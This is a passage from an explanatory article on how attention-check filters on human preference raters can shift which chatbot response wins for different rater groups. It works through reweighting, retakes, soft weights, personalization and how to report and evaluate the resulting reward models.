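| Drop them, then restore the 60:40 balance | 48% | 48% | 48% |

Equal weights give the right answer only if the raters who failed the check had read the responses. If they answered at random, A wins with 52%. Random labels can't reverse a majority when they are spread evenly, as in the earlier example, but here most of them replace the votes of group N. The group therefore loses some of its influence on the result, much as it would under an unfair check.

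The pass rates are the same in all three columns, so the company can't use them to tell which situation it is in. It needs to know why people in group N fail more often.

### Ways to reduce the bias

The company could test the check itself by inviting 100 people from each group to take it under supervision, with no reason to rush, so that it knows they are reading. If group N still passes only 60% of the time and group M 90%, the check is harder for N and the company should rewrite it. If both groups pass 90% of the time, N's lower pass rate at home probably reflects carelessness or working conditions. A 30-point gap would be about five times its standard error at this sample size, so even this small test could detect it.

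Letting people retake a failed check also helps. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' second experiment, 70% of the people who failed a check passed on their next attempt. If the same happened in both groups here, the pass rates would rise to 97% and 88%. A's share would fall from 53% to 49%, and B would win again. The Community Alignment team says it relied mainly on extra guidance to improve quality rather than on removing people.

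To restore the balance between groups, as in the last row of the table, the company must give each remaining member of group N a higher weight. If it starts with 1,000 raters, then 540 from M and 240 from N pass the check. Weights of 1/0.9 for M and 1/0.6 for N restore the original proportions. By Kish's formula, the 780 remaining raters then provide as much information as 750 equally weighted ones, so little precision is lost.

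This correction works only if the people who passed have the same preferences as the rest of their group. Suppose everyone had read the responses, but the members of group N who passed prefer A 25% of the time and those who failed never prefer it. The group's average is still 15%, but after reweighting A gets 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 25% = 52%, and the wrong response wins. If the filter removes everyone who holds an opinion, reweighting the remaining raters can't recover it.

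The company must also know which group each rater belongs to and decide what proportions it wants. The original 60:40 split may just reflect where the vendor found it easiest to hire. If the company wants its model to suit its users, it could match their proportions instead, but this would require personal information that it may not have and that some raters and users may not want to give.

Giving people who fail the check a lower weight, instead of removing them, reduces the damage from a faulty check but doesn't eliminate it. In the table, when everyone had read the responses, half weight brings A's share down from 53% to 50%, but A still leads by a fraction of a point. If the check is right and the people who failed did choose by length, half weight leaves A at 59%, so it corrects less of the bias than removing them would.

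Another approach is to train separate models for different groups or individuals, so that group N's preference for B doesn't compete with group M's preference for A. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings. All of those raters had passed the attention checks, so the result doesn't show that separate models can cope with inattention. If 40% of group N always choose the longer response, A, and the rest choose it 15% of the time, a model trained only on that group would learn that 49% of its members prefer A. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly object that personalization in general assumes each person has preferences to learn.

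Whatever method it chooses, a company can report its results with and without the weights, and for each group separately. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend publishing the results of consistency tests alongside a dataset so that others can judge how valid it is. If B wins under equal weights and A wins only after filtering, readers should at least know that the outcome depended on the choice of filter.

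Researchers have tested soft weights more directly than the other remedies on comparisons of chatbot responses. Huang and colleagues found that mild weights worked better than weights that could fall to zero, but they used AI judges to measure average quality, so their tests couldn't show whether any group had lost influence. Researchers have also trained personalized reward models on preference data. No published study appears to have measured the effect on a reward model of validating an attention check across groups of raters, or of rebalancing the groups after an attention filter.

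Such a study should test the model on each group's comparisons separately. In the original example, a reward model that ranks A first matches 70% of group M's choices and 15% of group N's, while one that ranks B first matches 30% and 85%. The test raters must not have gone through the same filter, or the filter would seem to have improved the model. The model that prefers A scores 48% on an unfiltered test set but 53% on a filtered one.
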